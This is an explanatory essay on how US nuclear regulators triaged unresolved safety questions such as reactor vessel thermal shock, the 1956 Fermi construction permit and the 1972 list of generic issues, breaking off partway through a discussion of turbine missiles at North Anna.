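# How regulators sort open safety questions by urgency and need for study, and what this offers AI evaluation

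## What is sorted, by whom, and into which groups

Regulators who review a reactor, a vaccine, a chemical or an AI model seldom settle every doubt about whether it is safe enough. The doubts that remain at the end of the review are open safety questions. Triage is the quick sorting of these questions into a few groups, which determine what the reviewers do first and what they do at all. Some questions need immediate action, while others need an experiment. If a question needs an experiment, someone must decide whether to delay approval until the result is known.

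In December 1972, for example, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts who advise the US nuclear regulator, sent the regulator's chairman a list of safety questions common to many plants, *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1972). One unsettled question was whether sudden cooling could crack the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. If a pipe breaks and the vessel loses its cooling water, emergency pumps flood the hot vessel with cold water. The committee wrote that a final position needed fracture data on irradiated steel, which a research programme had yet to supply.

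*Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels*, a 1982 draft by committee member Myer Bender, gives roughly this account of how cold water can make a flaw in the vessel wall grow. The water chills the inner surface of the wall while the metal behind it stays hot, which puts the inner surface in tension. A small flaw there concentrates the stress at its tip. For a crack of length 2a in a plate under a uniform stress σ, the stress intensity at the tip is K = σ√(πa). The crack starts to grow when K exceeds the steel's measured toughness, and it stops if it reaches metal where K is below a related "arrest" value. Toughness falls as the steel gets colder and as neutrons from the core make it brittle. Engineers in 1972 could estimate K, but they did not have enough toughness measurements on irradiated steel to compare it with.

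### Two questions, four groups

For any open safety question, reviewers can ask how soon harm could follow if nobody acts and whether they know enough to decide.

In a short guide, *Thermal Shock to Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1970), the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US nuclear regulator, had already assessed both the urgency of thermal shock and the need to study it. New vessel steel is ductile, and irradiation changes its toughness little in the first five years, so the staff judged the risk "acceptably small" for that long. But they did not know enough for a final judgment. The reactor vendors had calculated that a crack late in a vessel's life might run 30 to 60 percent of the way through the wall without the vessel failing, using toughness values that nobody had fully confirmed.

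Taken together, the two answers give four groups.

| | Reviewers know enough to decide | Reviewers do not know enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Harm could follow soon** | Act now | Hold the decision for prior study |
| **Harm is some way off** | Decide soon on what is known | Decide now and require follow-up study |

"Soon" here is relative. What matters is whether harm could arrive before the study does.

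An example of *act now* is a failure at the H. B. Robinson plant in April 1970. During hot testing, before any fuel was in the reactor, an overloaded connection broke and a safety valve blew off the main steam line. The cause was plain, and engineers redesigned the piping.

*Decide soon on what is known* covers questions that are waiting only for a reviewer. One item on the 1972 list, about pumps running too fast after a pipe break, already had its technical reports but still needed a decision.

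Prior study is a test, analysis or experiment that somebody must finish before the regulator decides. For example, under a July 1985 rule on thermal shock, a vessel whose embrittlement exceeds a set level cannot keep operating without a further evaluation of that particular plant. The legal database vLex reproduces an official notice that describes the rule.

Follow-up study is also compulsory, but it may finish after the decision. The AEC staff chose this approach for thermal shock in 1970. They expected the data within five years, and in the meantime they would not review the issue plant by plant unless an applicant proposed significant changes to approved core or vessel designs. In case the results were bad, they also required applicants to show that their designs did not rule out a remedy such as heating the vessel. Irradiation raises the temperature below which the steel turns brittle,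 and heating the vessel of a pressurized water reactor at 650°F for a week should undo 30 to 50 percent of that rise.

That seems a sound use of follow-up study, because the experiment would finish before the harm could develop, and a fix was available if the results were bad. The schedule was weaker, since twelve years later the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, were still investigating, partly because events at operating plants had changed the question.

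A fifth outcome is to drop the question. The NRC staff did this for one class of reactor in a draft evaluation of September 1982. In a boiling water reactor, sudden cooling condenses steam, which lowers the pressure, so a cold vessel under high pressure is improbable. The staff concluded that this was not a significant problem for these plants and went on with the others. They gave a reason that outsiders could check, which would not be possible if the question had simply stopped appearing on lists.

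### Urgent but not understood

For questions in the top right corner of the table, postponing a decision is safe if the system under review is not yet running. An unlicensed reactor, for example, cannot crack its vessel because it is not operating. These questions are harder than they look when a plant is already running, because the danger continues while the research continues.

Thermal shock moved into this group around 1980. At the Rancho Seco plant in 1978, operators let cold feedwater flow at full capacity to the steam generator of a shut-down reactor. The vessel cooled sharply while injection pumps kept the system under pressure, adding pressure stress to the thermal stress. Bender noted that this vessel had not absorbed enough neutrons to fracture. He also listed five conditions that all had to hold for a vessel to break, including a large enough flaw in the wrong place and at the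 wrong angle. He reported that many experts doubted the danger was serious if operators took reasonable care.

They may have been right, but overcooling itself was not rare. The NRC staff counted eight overcooling events in 350 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or about one every 44 reactor-years. In August 1981 the NRC had written to the owners of eight plants with older types of vessel. At the average rate, eight plants would have about half an event during a three-year study. Most such events would do no damage, and this estimate doesn't measure how many vessels would break, but it does show that waiting for better data also carried a risk.

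According to a 1981 NRC letter, the staff decided to speed up their evaluation. That spring they concluded that no plant needed immediate licensing action, although much more study was necessary. In March 1982 the NRC's chairman, N. J. Palladino, asked the ACRS for its views on short-term steps to make a severe accident less likely. Improvements to operating procedures and operator training were already under way.

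Those improvements were an interim measure, a temporary restriction or safeguard that holds while a question is under study. Interim measures work because lowering a risk often takes less knowledge than measuring it. An operator who keeps a cold vessel from coming under high pressure does not need to know exactly how tough the steel is. But an interim measure can fail unnoticed if everyone gets used to it and the study never ends. In their draft, the staff addressed this by proposing that any plant within three years of a set embrittlement limit submit a detailed evaluation and justify its continued operation. The oldest and most brittle vessels would therefore come first.

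### Severity, urgency and ignorance

A label such as "high priority" can mean that the possible harm is severe (severity), that it could come soon (urgency), or that nobody understands it well (ignorance). The severity of thermal shock stayed the same, since a ruptured vessel threatens the cooling of the core. Its urgency was low in 1970 and rose as the vessels aged. Ignorance fell as measurements came in, then rose again after an event at Rancho Seco combined cold and pressure in a way the 1970 guide did not cover.

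Distinguishing severity, urgency and ignorance matters because each has a different remedy. Study reduces ignorance but doesn't make the plant safer in the meantime. An interim measure reduces urgency. Reducing severity usually requires changing the reactor or building something around it. When the ACRS reviewed the Piqua reactor in 1959, it would not call the project free of undue public hazard without a more substantial containment, which the applicant agreed to provide. Sorting by severity alone would have put thermal shock near the top in 1970, when the vessels were new and the useful data were years away.

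### Who does the sorting

The NRC licenses and oversees civilian reactors in the United States. A small group of commissioners heads it, and a permanent staff does most of the reviewing. An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who review the evidence and advise the regulator, which makes the final decision.

The ACRS has existed by statute since 1957 and may have up to 15 members. It is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who also appoint its members, according to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The two kinds of review differ too. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, describe the staff's review as largely a check of compliance, often done in separate compartments, and the committee's as a look at the whole plant from the top down. (Meserve is a former chairman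 of the NRC.)

The committee cannot grant or refuse a licence, or order an applicant to do anything. If its report contains recommendations, the staff publish a response explaining what they will change or why they will change nothing, and the commissioners settle any disagreement. The committee's advice can still affect applicants. For the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi, the committee said that the staff should be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the river, and the staff then asked the applicant for more information and analysis. Bowen and colleagues cite the committee's own count for fiscal year 2023, which found that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of its recommendations in full and the rest in part. That share is high for a body with no power to compel, though it doesn't measure how much the advice improved safety.

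### Stages, and why there is a queue

Licensing in stages, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later, also lets reviewers defer an open question. When Kairos Power applied to build its Hermes and Hermes 2 reactors, the ACRS recommended both construction permits but named novel features and related issues that the company would have to address at the operating-licence stage. The same work can thus be follow-up study for the construction permit and prior study for the operating licence. Staging helps only if the remedies are still possible after the early approval, which is why the AEC staff asked about heating the vessel before anyone had built it.

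Reviewers have limited time for this work. ACRS members serve part-time. *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026), a recruitment notice in the Federal Register, calls for about 100 days a year and caps paid days at 130. With nine members over the past year, the committee has had roughly 900 working days for everything it does. The full committee meets about ten times a year. One reactor can use up a good deal of that time. Hermes took five subcommittee meetings and about 53 hours, while Hermes 2, which has the same type of design, took three meetings and about 19 hours.

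Bowen and colleagues found that the committee's reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of the total time for new reactor licensing, so the committee is not the main bottleneck. Their data predate the committee's recent efforts to work faster. The NRC's staff are also stretched. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026) reported unusually high attrition and a White House budget plan that would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* quotes NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told senators in May 2026 that the agency was meeting its faster schedules because it was working "pretty much in a one-at-a-time framework", and that handling several applications for different technologies at once would be harder. Another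 commissioner, Douglas Weaver, answered that the agency was changing how it does licensing, not just doing the old work faster with fewer people.

When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, it forms a review queue, an ordered list of questions or applications waiting for a reviewer's time. The NRC uses different rules to order different queues. Its 1982 draft sorted vessels by urgency. Its new procedures for contested licensing hearings, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) summarizes, sort cases into three tracks by complexity and expected length of review. These criteria are closer to measuring how much work a case will take than how dangerous it is.

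The ACRS now sorts mainly by novelty. In 2026 it picked five topics from a large proposed rule and reviewed only their ["unique, novel, and noteworthy"]() aspects, according to its letter.

A direct final rule that the NRC published on 17 November 2026 would write this focus into its regulations. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*.

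Novel designs are generally less well understood, so a scarce expert's time probably does go further on a first-of-a-kind coolant than on a design the committee has already approved. But novelty is a poor guide to urgency. Thermal shock became urgent in old plants of familiar design, and under the new rule the Commission would no longer have to send the committee applications to extend such plants' licences. The NRC's announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), does include "emerging safety issues" in the committee's scope. The Commission could still refer a question of this kind, as Palladino did in 1982, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

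## The Fermi reactor permit of 1956: building before the questions are answered

The ACRS became a statutory body because of a dispute over one reactor. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of 14 electric utilities and 7 equipment manufacturers, applied to the AEC to build a fast breeder reactor, later named Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo.

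Most power reactors use water to cool the fuel, and the water also slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A fast reactor works with neutrons at full speed, so it uses liquid sodium, which carries heat away without slowing the neutrons much. Some neutrons escape the core into a blanket of uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which later heard the case, PRDC's reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. It would be the largest fast breeder in the United States, though not the first.

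### A permit with a condition

The ACRS told the AEC privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. As Bowen and colleagues recount, the committee was also unsure whether PRDC could settle these concerns on the proposed timetable. It advised the AEC to expand its own breeder experiments and collect more data.

The doubt about timing mattered most for the construction permit, because building first was safe only if the studies finished before the reactor started up. The committee was not confident they would.

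PRDC agreed to run tests on the points the committee had raised. On 2 August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one for a permit. The AEC issued it two days later without a public hearing, which the law did not yet require. PRDC could build the reactor but not operate it. To get an operating licence, it would have to submit a final hazards report showing "reasonable assurance" that the finished design would not endanger the public.

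The AEC later explained that it did not wait because designers of a new reactor finish many features after construction has begun, and because PRDC would save several years by building and doing research at the same time.

### Making the committee's reports public

Hardly anyone outside the AEC could check this arrangement, because ACRS reports were internal documents. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, learned what the ACRS had concluded from Thomas Murray, the commissioner who had voted no. The committee demanded the report, but the AEC offered it only in confidence, and the committee refused. The AEC also turned down a request for the report from Michigan's governor.

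The AEC defended secrecy partly by arguing that publicity might make its advisers less candid. In a 1957 study, the Joint Committee's staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because other people could read them, and that a published report would give the parties at a hearing something to cross-examine. Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, supported a strong advisory committee but thought public controversy might discourage people from joining it.

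Later in 1957 Congress passed Public Law 85-256, which established the ACRS by statute and required it to review every application for a commercial power reactor. The law also made the committee's reports public, except where they contained classified information.

This was a large improvement for postponed questions, whatever its effect on candour. With a public report, anyone can compare the doubts raised at the permit stage with the answers given at the licence stage. In 1956, PRDC's neighbours could not even find out which questions the company still had to answer.

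### The rule on missing information

The AEC issued the permit under one of its own regulations, 10 CFR 50.35 (section 50.35 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). In the wording that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1961, an applicant who could not yet supply all the technical information had to explain why, list what was missing and say roughly when it would be ready. The AEC could then issue a provisional construction permit if it was satisfied that:

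- it had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could be built and operated at that location without undue risk, and
- the applicant would supply the rest.

Before the reactor could operate, the AEC also had to evaluate its final design and find reasonable assurance that it would not endanger the public. An applicant could therefore leave a question open if it named the question and gave an approximate date for answering it.

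But the regulation did not require anyone to state in advance what test result would lead the AEC to refuse a licence. It also did not require anyone to show that a remedy would still be possible after construction, as the AEC staff asked applicants to do for thermal shock in 1970.

### Can the safety finding wait?

Three labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers, challenged the permit at the end of August 1956. After long hearings, the AEC upheld it in December 1958, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor of this type could operate at the site without undue risk. It upheld the permit again in a final decision in May 1959, but this time made the finding only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It added that nobody had positively established that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant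 quantities of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms.

PRDC nearly lost its permit because of that admission. In June 1960 a divided appeals court set the AEC's order aside. Judge Edgerton (1960), in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, read the new phrase to mean that the reactor was likely enough to be safe to justify building it, a weaker claim than that it could operate safely. He held that the Atomic Energy Act required the stronger finding before construction. The AEC was confident that research already under way would supply the missing evidence, but Edgerton considered this a prediction about science that could not replace a safety finding. He also thought Congress would want compelling reasons before anyone put a reactor within 30 miles of two million people.

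The Supreme Court reversed his decision in 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, began with the Act's separate steps for construction and operation. The Act requires a finding of "adequate protection" before operation but does not specify what the AEC must find before construction. The AEC had filled this gap with a regulation requiring assurance about a general type of reactor before construction and about a final design before operation.

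Brennan thought the AEC had good reason to separate the two. Reactor technology was changing fast, and builders might solve a problem during construction that had looked impossible at the start. The AEC had also used the procedure for all nine provisional permits it had granted for developmental power reactors, and had described it many times to the Joint Committee, which had never suggested changing it. Brennan found no requirement for Edgerton's "compelling reasons" in the statute or the regulations.

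Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He relied partly on a 1954 congressional report on the bill, which said the AEC would have to issue a licence if a company built its plant as the permit specified. On that reading, the AEC has to judge safety before construction or lose its chance. Brennan called the sentence in the report inadvertent. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then fail to get a licence, but Congress had left the bill unchanged.

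The two justices also disagreed about an exchange in the Senate. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the AEC from issuing construction permits before it had completed the licensing procedures. He dropped it when the senator managing the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Brennan thought Humphrey was asking about hearings and other procedures, while Douglas thought he was asking about safety. The majority's reading fits the separate steps in the Act more naturally, but it is hard to reconcile with this exchange, because Humphrey had said plainly that he feared a large investment would prejudice the later decision.

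### Money already spent

Douglas shared that fear. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Edgerton had warned that pressure to allow operation "may be irresistible".

Brennan would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers, and he listed the safeguards in place. The AEC had conceded that it had no authority to consider PRDC's investment when it ruled on the operating licence, and PRDC knew it was building at its own risk. Before the reactor could run, the ACRS had to publish a report, the unions could speak at a hearing, and the AEC had to make a safety finding that a court could review. Even then, PRDC could raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

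These safeguards work best against an official who openly considers the money already spent on the plant. They work less well against one who sincerely ignores the money but interprets an ambiguous test result a little more favorably because the plant is finished, since a court reviewing the record would struggle to distinguish that interpretation from an impartial one.

Later events are consistent with the dissent's worry but don't prove it. PRDC had estimated a total cost of about $44 million, including research before construction and administration through test operation. Time magazine later described Fermi as an $85 million plant, nearly twice the estimate. The AEC licensed the reactor, as Edgerton had thought highly probable if the permit stood.

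But the AEC would also have licensed it if the tests had simply gone well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AEC immune to pressure would have licensed the finished plant with probability 0.8, and an AEC that always gave in to pressure with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the licence then raises the odds that the AEC gave in by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. A longer record is more informative. In its early years the NRC never refused a licence for a power plant, but even this is ambiguous, because an applicant that expects a refusal can change its design or withdraw.

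A better test would be a case where research on a postponed question produced bad results, and the regulator had to choose between acting on the evidence and protecting the investment. Such cases would be easier to judge if regulators wrote down which results would rule out a licence when they issued the permit. The condition in PRDC's permit did not specify any such results.

Construction also removes some options, even if the later review is honest. Once the plant was built, more research could still improve the reactor, and the AEC could demand design changes, limit the power or refuse to let it run. But the AEC could not move the plant away from the 31,300 people who lived within ten miles. The case for settling doubts before construction is therefore stronger for the site than for equipment that workers can replace. The regulation partly addressed this by requiring assurance about "the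 proposed location" before the AEC issued a construction permit.

### The partial meltdown of October 1966

In June and August 1966, workers at Fermi found abnormally hot sodium coming out of some of the fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that make up the core, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. The operators suspected a blockage, moved some assemblies around to investigate, and started the reactor again (Touran 2022). On 5 October, at about 30 percent of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Two assemblies had partly melted because a loose piece of zirconium had blocked 97 percent of their coolant flow.

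The zirconium came from a safety device. Designers had recognised that if the sodium stopped flowing altogether and the core melted, molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and form a critical mass, enough to sustain a chain reaction. To prevent this, they fitted cone-shaped flow guides below the core that steered sodium upwards in normal operation and would spread out the molten fuel in a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that a thin zirconium liner protected the guides from the heat. The guides were a late addition to the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit,’ America’s nuclear power industry faces* (2016), and Touran dates the zirconium to 1959.

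The accident bears on the broadest question from 1956, whether the reactor could run at this site without endangering the public. Michigan News Source, citing the NRC, reports that fuel melted but no elevated radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. That is reassuring about a small accident, but it doesn't show how the plant would have fared in a larger one, which was the greater worry for a reactor so close to Detroit.

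The cause, however, was new. The zirconium went in about three years after the ACRS reviewed the application, so the committee could hardly have listed this part among its concerns in 1956. The liner dealt with one safety question but raised the question of whether it would stay attached. It also turned out to be unnecessary. Engineers later concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible, and workers left the missing liners off when they repaired the reactor, which restarted several years later.

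The work done to close open questions can therefore raise new ones that are not on the list. When an applicant adds a device to settle a doubt, reviewers need to ask how the device could fail. Stricter study before the 1956 permit would not have caught this fault unless the reviewers had also reviewed the design again after it changed.

The cause of the hot sodium in the summer of 1966 was a separate open question, and it was urgent because the reactor was already running. The operators investigated partly by running the reactor again, which exposed the fuel to the fault they were looking for, though low power probably limited the damage. Inspecting the reactor while it was shut down would have been safer but slow, since workers cannot see through sodium and have to keep air away from it.

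### Hermes and Kemmerer

The NRC still issues construction permits while some safety questions are open. Kairos Power received permits for Hermes in 2023 and Hermes 2 in 2024. Hermes is a small demonstration reactor, so building it can also provide data before anyone builds a large plant of the same kind. The ACRS had a similar aim in 1956 when it recommended more breeder experiments.

TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is closer to Fermi because it too is a sodium-cooled fast reactor meant to produce power. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported a construction permit for it in a letter of 16 November 2025. The committee's *Summary Report* (2025) lists several improvements over older sodium reactors, including two passive ways of removing heat and two different ways of stopping the chain reaction. The plant can shut down safely without electrical power or operator action.

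The committee also named the areas that need special attention at the operating-licence stage.

| Left for the operating licence | What reviewers still need to know |
| --- | --- |
| Functional containment | Whether several barriers together will hold in radioactive material, in place of a single pressure-tight building |
| Reactivity accidents | How the plant responds if the chain reaction suddenly speeds up |
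| Passive cooling | Whether evidence confirms that the design removes heat as predicted |
| Sodium fires | How the finished design prevents fires or limits their damage |
| Seismic design | How the plant withstands earthquakes |
| Risk assessment and defence in depth | What the completed accident analysis shows, and whether other protections remain if one fails |
| Uncertainties and safety margins | How far off the calculations could be, and how much room that leaves |

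Some of this is ordinary design work that TerraPower has yet to finish. Passive cooling needs evidence that the calculations are right. The risk assessment is more awkward to postpone. TerraPower is the first applicant for a power reactor to use the Licensing Modernization Project method, which concentrates the safety case on whatever contributes most to the overall risk. Engineers identify those contributors largely through a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each sequence of failures is and how much harm it would do.

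At the construction stage this assessment is incomplete. If the final version ranks the accidents differently, equipment that looked unimportant when it was installed could turn out to matter. The committee considered TerraPower's use of the method acceptable for this stage. It agreed with the NRC staff, who expect the company to complete the detailed design, analysis and technology qualification before the operating licence review.

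The NRC has a better basis for postponing these questions than the AEC had in 1956, because this time the committee supports the permit and outsiders can check the operating review against a public list. However, the committee's summary does not specify which results would rule out a licence, so this permit still has some of the weakness of PRDC's.

In May 2025, six months before the committee's letter, the NRC allowed some construction at Kemmerer to start ahead of the permit, according to PRIA's *Nuclear project gets permission to pour foundations before full construction approval* (2025), a summary of an official notice. The exemption covered work such as driving piles and installing foundations for parts that do not affect reactor safety. TerraPower could still change the safety features, but it was spending money on the site before the NRC had finished judging the application.

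For another reactor, the X-energy Xe-100, committee member Petti recommended postponing the review as well as the answer. X-energy had submitted a plan for qualifying the graphite in the core, but the data on how graphite behaves at low temperatures and under intense radiation had major gaps. Because so much research remained, Petti advised leaving the plan until just before or during the construction-permit review. This seems a sensible use of scarce time, since the question stays on the schedule and nobody has to review a preliminary document twice.

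The NRC's 2026 rule on the committee's scope would not by itself end the reviews of a plant before construction and again before operation. As Bowen and colleagues point out, the Atomic Energy Act requires the ACRS to review applications for both construction permits and operating licences, and the NRC cannot repeal a statute by regulation. The rule would instead reduce how much the committee examines each time, by concentrating its reviews on novel features. Functional containment would probably count as novel, but seismic design and safety margins might not, even if questions about them were still open. The NRC staff could then have to follow up those items from the committee's 2025 list on their own.

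## The reactor committee's list of unsettled questions, 1972 to 1981

The Fermi permit left open questions about one unusual reactor. The water-cooled reactors that American utilities were building by the early 1970s were much more alike, so the same safety question could come up in one application after another. A generic issue is a safety question that many plants share and that the regulator handles once for all of them.

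For some years the ACRS had covered older generic issues with a standard paragraph in its reports, which left the AEC's staff and the applicant to deal with them "as suitable approaches are developed". The reports were public, but the paragraph did not identify the issues. The ACRS named them in its letter of 18 December 1972, which listed 47 items. The committee considered the 25 items in Group I resolved, and the 22 in Group II were still pending.

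### What "resolved" meant

The committee called an item resolved once it and the AEC's licensing staff had reached a specific conclusion or policy decision. Written guides, regulations and engineering codes covered 20 of the 25 resolved items. Four more rested on positions the committee and the staff had agreed on, such as a rule that plants keep seven days of diesel fuel for emergency power. The last rested on tests and operating experience with a type of pump.

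Plants could still have different protections after an item was resolved. The ACRS noted that requirements might vary with a plant's site and construction date, especially where a new rule would mean altering an existing plant. It also said that engineers might keep looking for improvements. In March 1975 it added that resolving an item did not mean experience had been satisfactory.

The committee and the staff would weigh each pending item plant by plant until they had a general answer. Licensing could therefore continue while all 22 questions were open.

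Later reports kept the two groups and added lettered subgroups. Group IA held items resolved between December 1972 and February 1974, and IB held those resolved in the following year. New pending items went into IIA, IIB and so on, and by November 1977 the letters had reached IE and IIE. The letters recorded when an item joined the list or left the pending group, not its importance. For example, IIA included an accident in which a control rod drops out of the core of a boiling water reactor. This item moved to IE in 1977, after an NRC review concluded that the consequences would not be severe.

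The number of pending items rose from 22 in 1972 to 25 in March 1979. *Status of Generic Items*, a July 1980 memo by a committee staff engineer (Major 1980), shows 77 items in the committee's March 1979 report, of which 52 were resolved. The committee had closed 27 items since 1972 and added 30. Some of the additions came from splitting old items, but on these figures the committee and the staff were roughly keeping pace with new questions without reducing the backlog.

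### Sorting the 22 pending questions

The 1972 letter has a line or two on what each pending item still needed, which is enough to sort most of the list by need for study. The last column shows how many items in each row the ACRS had fully moved to its resolved groups by November 1977.

| Still missing in 1972 | Items | Resolved by November 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decision or a formal rule | Leak detection; heat-sensitized stainless steel; radioactive waste; leaking steam-line valves; pumps running too fast after a pipe break | 4 of 5 |
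| Evaluation of data in hand | Broken pipes whipping about; equipment that must work after a pipe break; containment sprays; containment relief valves; failure to shut down | 4 of 5 |
| New research, analysis or development | Thermal shock to the vessel; fuel behaviour in abnormal conditions; emergency core cooling; detecting damaged fuel; vibration and loose parts; emergency power at shared sites; instruments for following an accident; automatic shutdown in earthquakes | 2 of 8 |
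| Unclear from the entry | Turbine fragments; a core whose reactivity rises as it heats; fixed detectors in the core; several components failing from one cause | 2 of 4 |

A few of these placements are debatable, and the numbers are small. Still, the notes were a fair guide to how long an item would stay on the list. Eight of the ten items that needed only a decision or an evaluation had left the pending group within five years, against two of the eight that needed new work. (The committee had partly resolved two others in that row, emergency core cooling and the detection of damaged fuel.)

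The pump question shows how such a note can mislead. In 1972 it seemed to need only a decision. Five years later the committee still listed it that way in its summary, but reported in its longer description that engineers were testing scaled-down pumps. Conservative estimates suggested that a pump could speed up enough to break apart and throw out fragments. Either the technical reports available in 1972 had not settled the matter, or the reviewers wanted more evidence once they looked closely.

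The committee did not rank the pending items by urgency, and the amount of research an item still needed did not always show how urgent it was. Thermal shock needed years of research, but in 1972 most vessels were too new to be at much risk. A failure to shut down was more urgent because it could happen at any running reactor on any day, even though it needed only evaluation.

### Failure to shut down, 1972 to 1984

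An anticipated transient is a disturbance that operators expect during the life of a plant, such as the loss of a pump or a turbine stopping suddenly. It is normally followed by a scram, in which the control rods enter the core within seconds and end the chain reaction. In an "anticipated transient without scram", the rods stay out and the core keeps producing more heat than the plant can readily remove. In a pressurized water reactor, the pressure can then climb far above its normal level.

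In 1972 the applicants had already supplied data on this problem, but the data needed evaluation so that the AEC could decide the matter for both operating plants and plants under construction. The AEC issued a technical report in September 1973, nine months after the committee's letter. Based on that report, the committee moved the item to its resolved group.

In November 1977 the committee explained that some items on its resolved list were resolved only "in an administrative sense", with technical evaluation and satisfactory implementation still to come. Its example was failure to shut down. The same report listed multiple failures in shutdown systems as a pending item of the highest priority, and the NRC staff were handling both items under one task.

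According to Major, by July 1980 the NRC still had no plan for putting a solution into plants and had not fully established the technical basis for one. The staff had proposed a technical solution that spring, but it was still only a proposal in November 1981, when the NRC's licensing staff wrote to the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana to ask how it was dealing with the problem (Schwencer 1981, *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*). By then, the staff had also proposed that the NRC write a rule.

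In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed twice within four days at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. Both times the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods did not open on the automatic signal, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. Nobody recognised the first failure until after the second. In 1984 the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, a rule that required plants to install backup equipment for this kind of event.

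The two failures at Salem probably made the rule harder to put off, but they cannot fully explain it, because the staff had already proposed rulemaking. The operators prevented any damage, so the delay did no harm there. But the failures, which came ten years after the committee had listed the question, showed that the automatic system could fail in practice.

The 1972 note correctly listed evaluation as the next step, and the AEC produced its report quickly. The note did not indicate how long the NRC would need to agree on a remedy and require it, which took more than ten years. An entry with separate dates for the decision, the written requirement and the installation of equipment would have made this delay obvious.

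*Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a report by the advocacy group Project on Government Oversight, said that plants rarely fixed safety problems promptly, even after the NRC had "resolved" them, and ran for years with known flaws. The item on failure to shut down fits that description well. But one item doesn't show how common the pattern was, and some others on the 1972 list ended in published guides within about a year.

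### Licensing a plant with questions open

The committee's plant-by-plant rule did not require anyone to publish why a particular plant could run with a question still open. The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, which reviewed licensing decisions inside the agency, began requiring a published reason on 23 November 1977, in a ruling on the construction of the River Bend plant.

The board said that the staff's safety report for a plant should assess each significant generic question that was still open. Readers should be able to find the assessment there without searching other documents. As Schwencer's letter quotes the ruling, the report might show that:

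- the problem was already solved for this reactor,
- there was a reasonable basis for expecting a solution before the reactor started up, or
- the problem would not affect safety until the reactor had run for several years, and other means would keep it safe if no solution had arrived by then.

The last of these resembles the AEC staff's 1970 argument about thermal shock. It combines an estimate of when harm could begin with a fallback in case the research is late. PRDC's permit for Fermi had no comparable fallback.

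When the staff applied the ruling in 1981, they asked River Bend's owner about twelve open issues. For each, they asked what research the company was relying on, what interim measures it had in place, and what it could do if the research did not produce the expected result.

North Anna, a two-unit plant in Virginia, was a harder case because Unit 1 had received its full-power licence in April 1978. In a ruling later that year, the appeal board looked at generic issues that none of the parties had contested. That December, an NRC lawyer told the commissioners that parts of the staff's safety report were so brief that the board had to search the rest of the record to find out whether anyone had examined the issues (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Discussion of Sua Sponte Review Standards*, unofficial transcript, 1978). The board was satisfied on all but one of the issues.

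The board ordered the staff to explain in detail why the plant could operate while the studies continued, and to list every measure that made up for the missing answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reply Brief, Amicus Curiae* (1978) quotes the board's test, which required the staff's treatment of an issue to be at least plausible and, if it proved sound, good enough to justify operation. This standard is modest, since a plausible explanation can be wrong, but it gave critics a specific argument to dispute.

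### The turbine at North Anna

The remaining issue was turbine missiles. A steam turbine has heavy steel disks that spin at high speed. If one breaks, pieces weighing two or three tons can fly off at a few hundred miles an hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that such a piece could go through about six feet of reinforced concrete.

The chance of serious damage is the product of three probabilities:

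P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P₁ is the probability that the turbine throws off a piece, P₂ the probability that the piece hits a structure or system important to safety, and P₃ the probability that the hit does unacceptable damage. NRC guidance set a limit of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) a year for their product, P. The ACRS had estimated P₁ at about 10⁻⁴ from past failures. If that is an annual figure, P₂ × P₃ has to be below one in a thousand to meet the limit.

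The staff argued that North Anna was safe enough because their estimates were conservative. They had used the historical failure rate, although newer turbines had better materials and controls. They had assumed a number of pieces per broken disk that might be too high. They had also set P₃ to 1, which counted every hit as damage.

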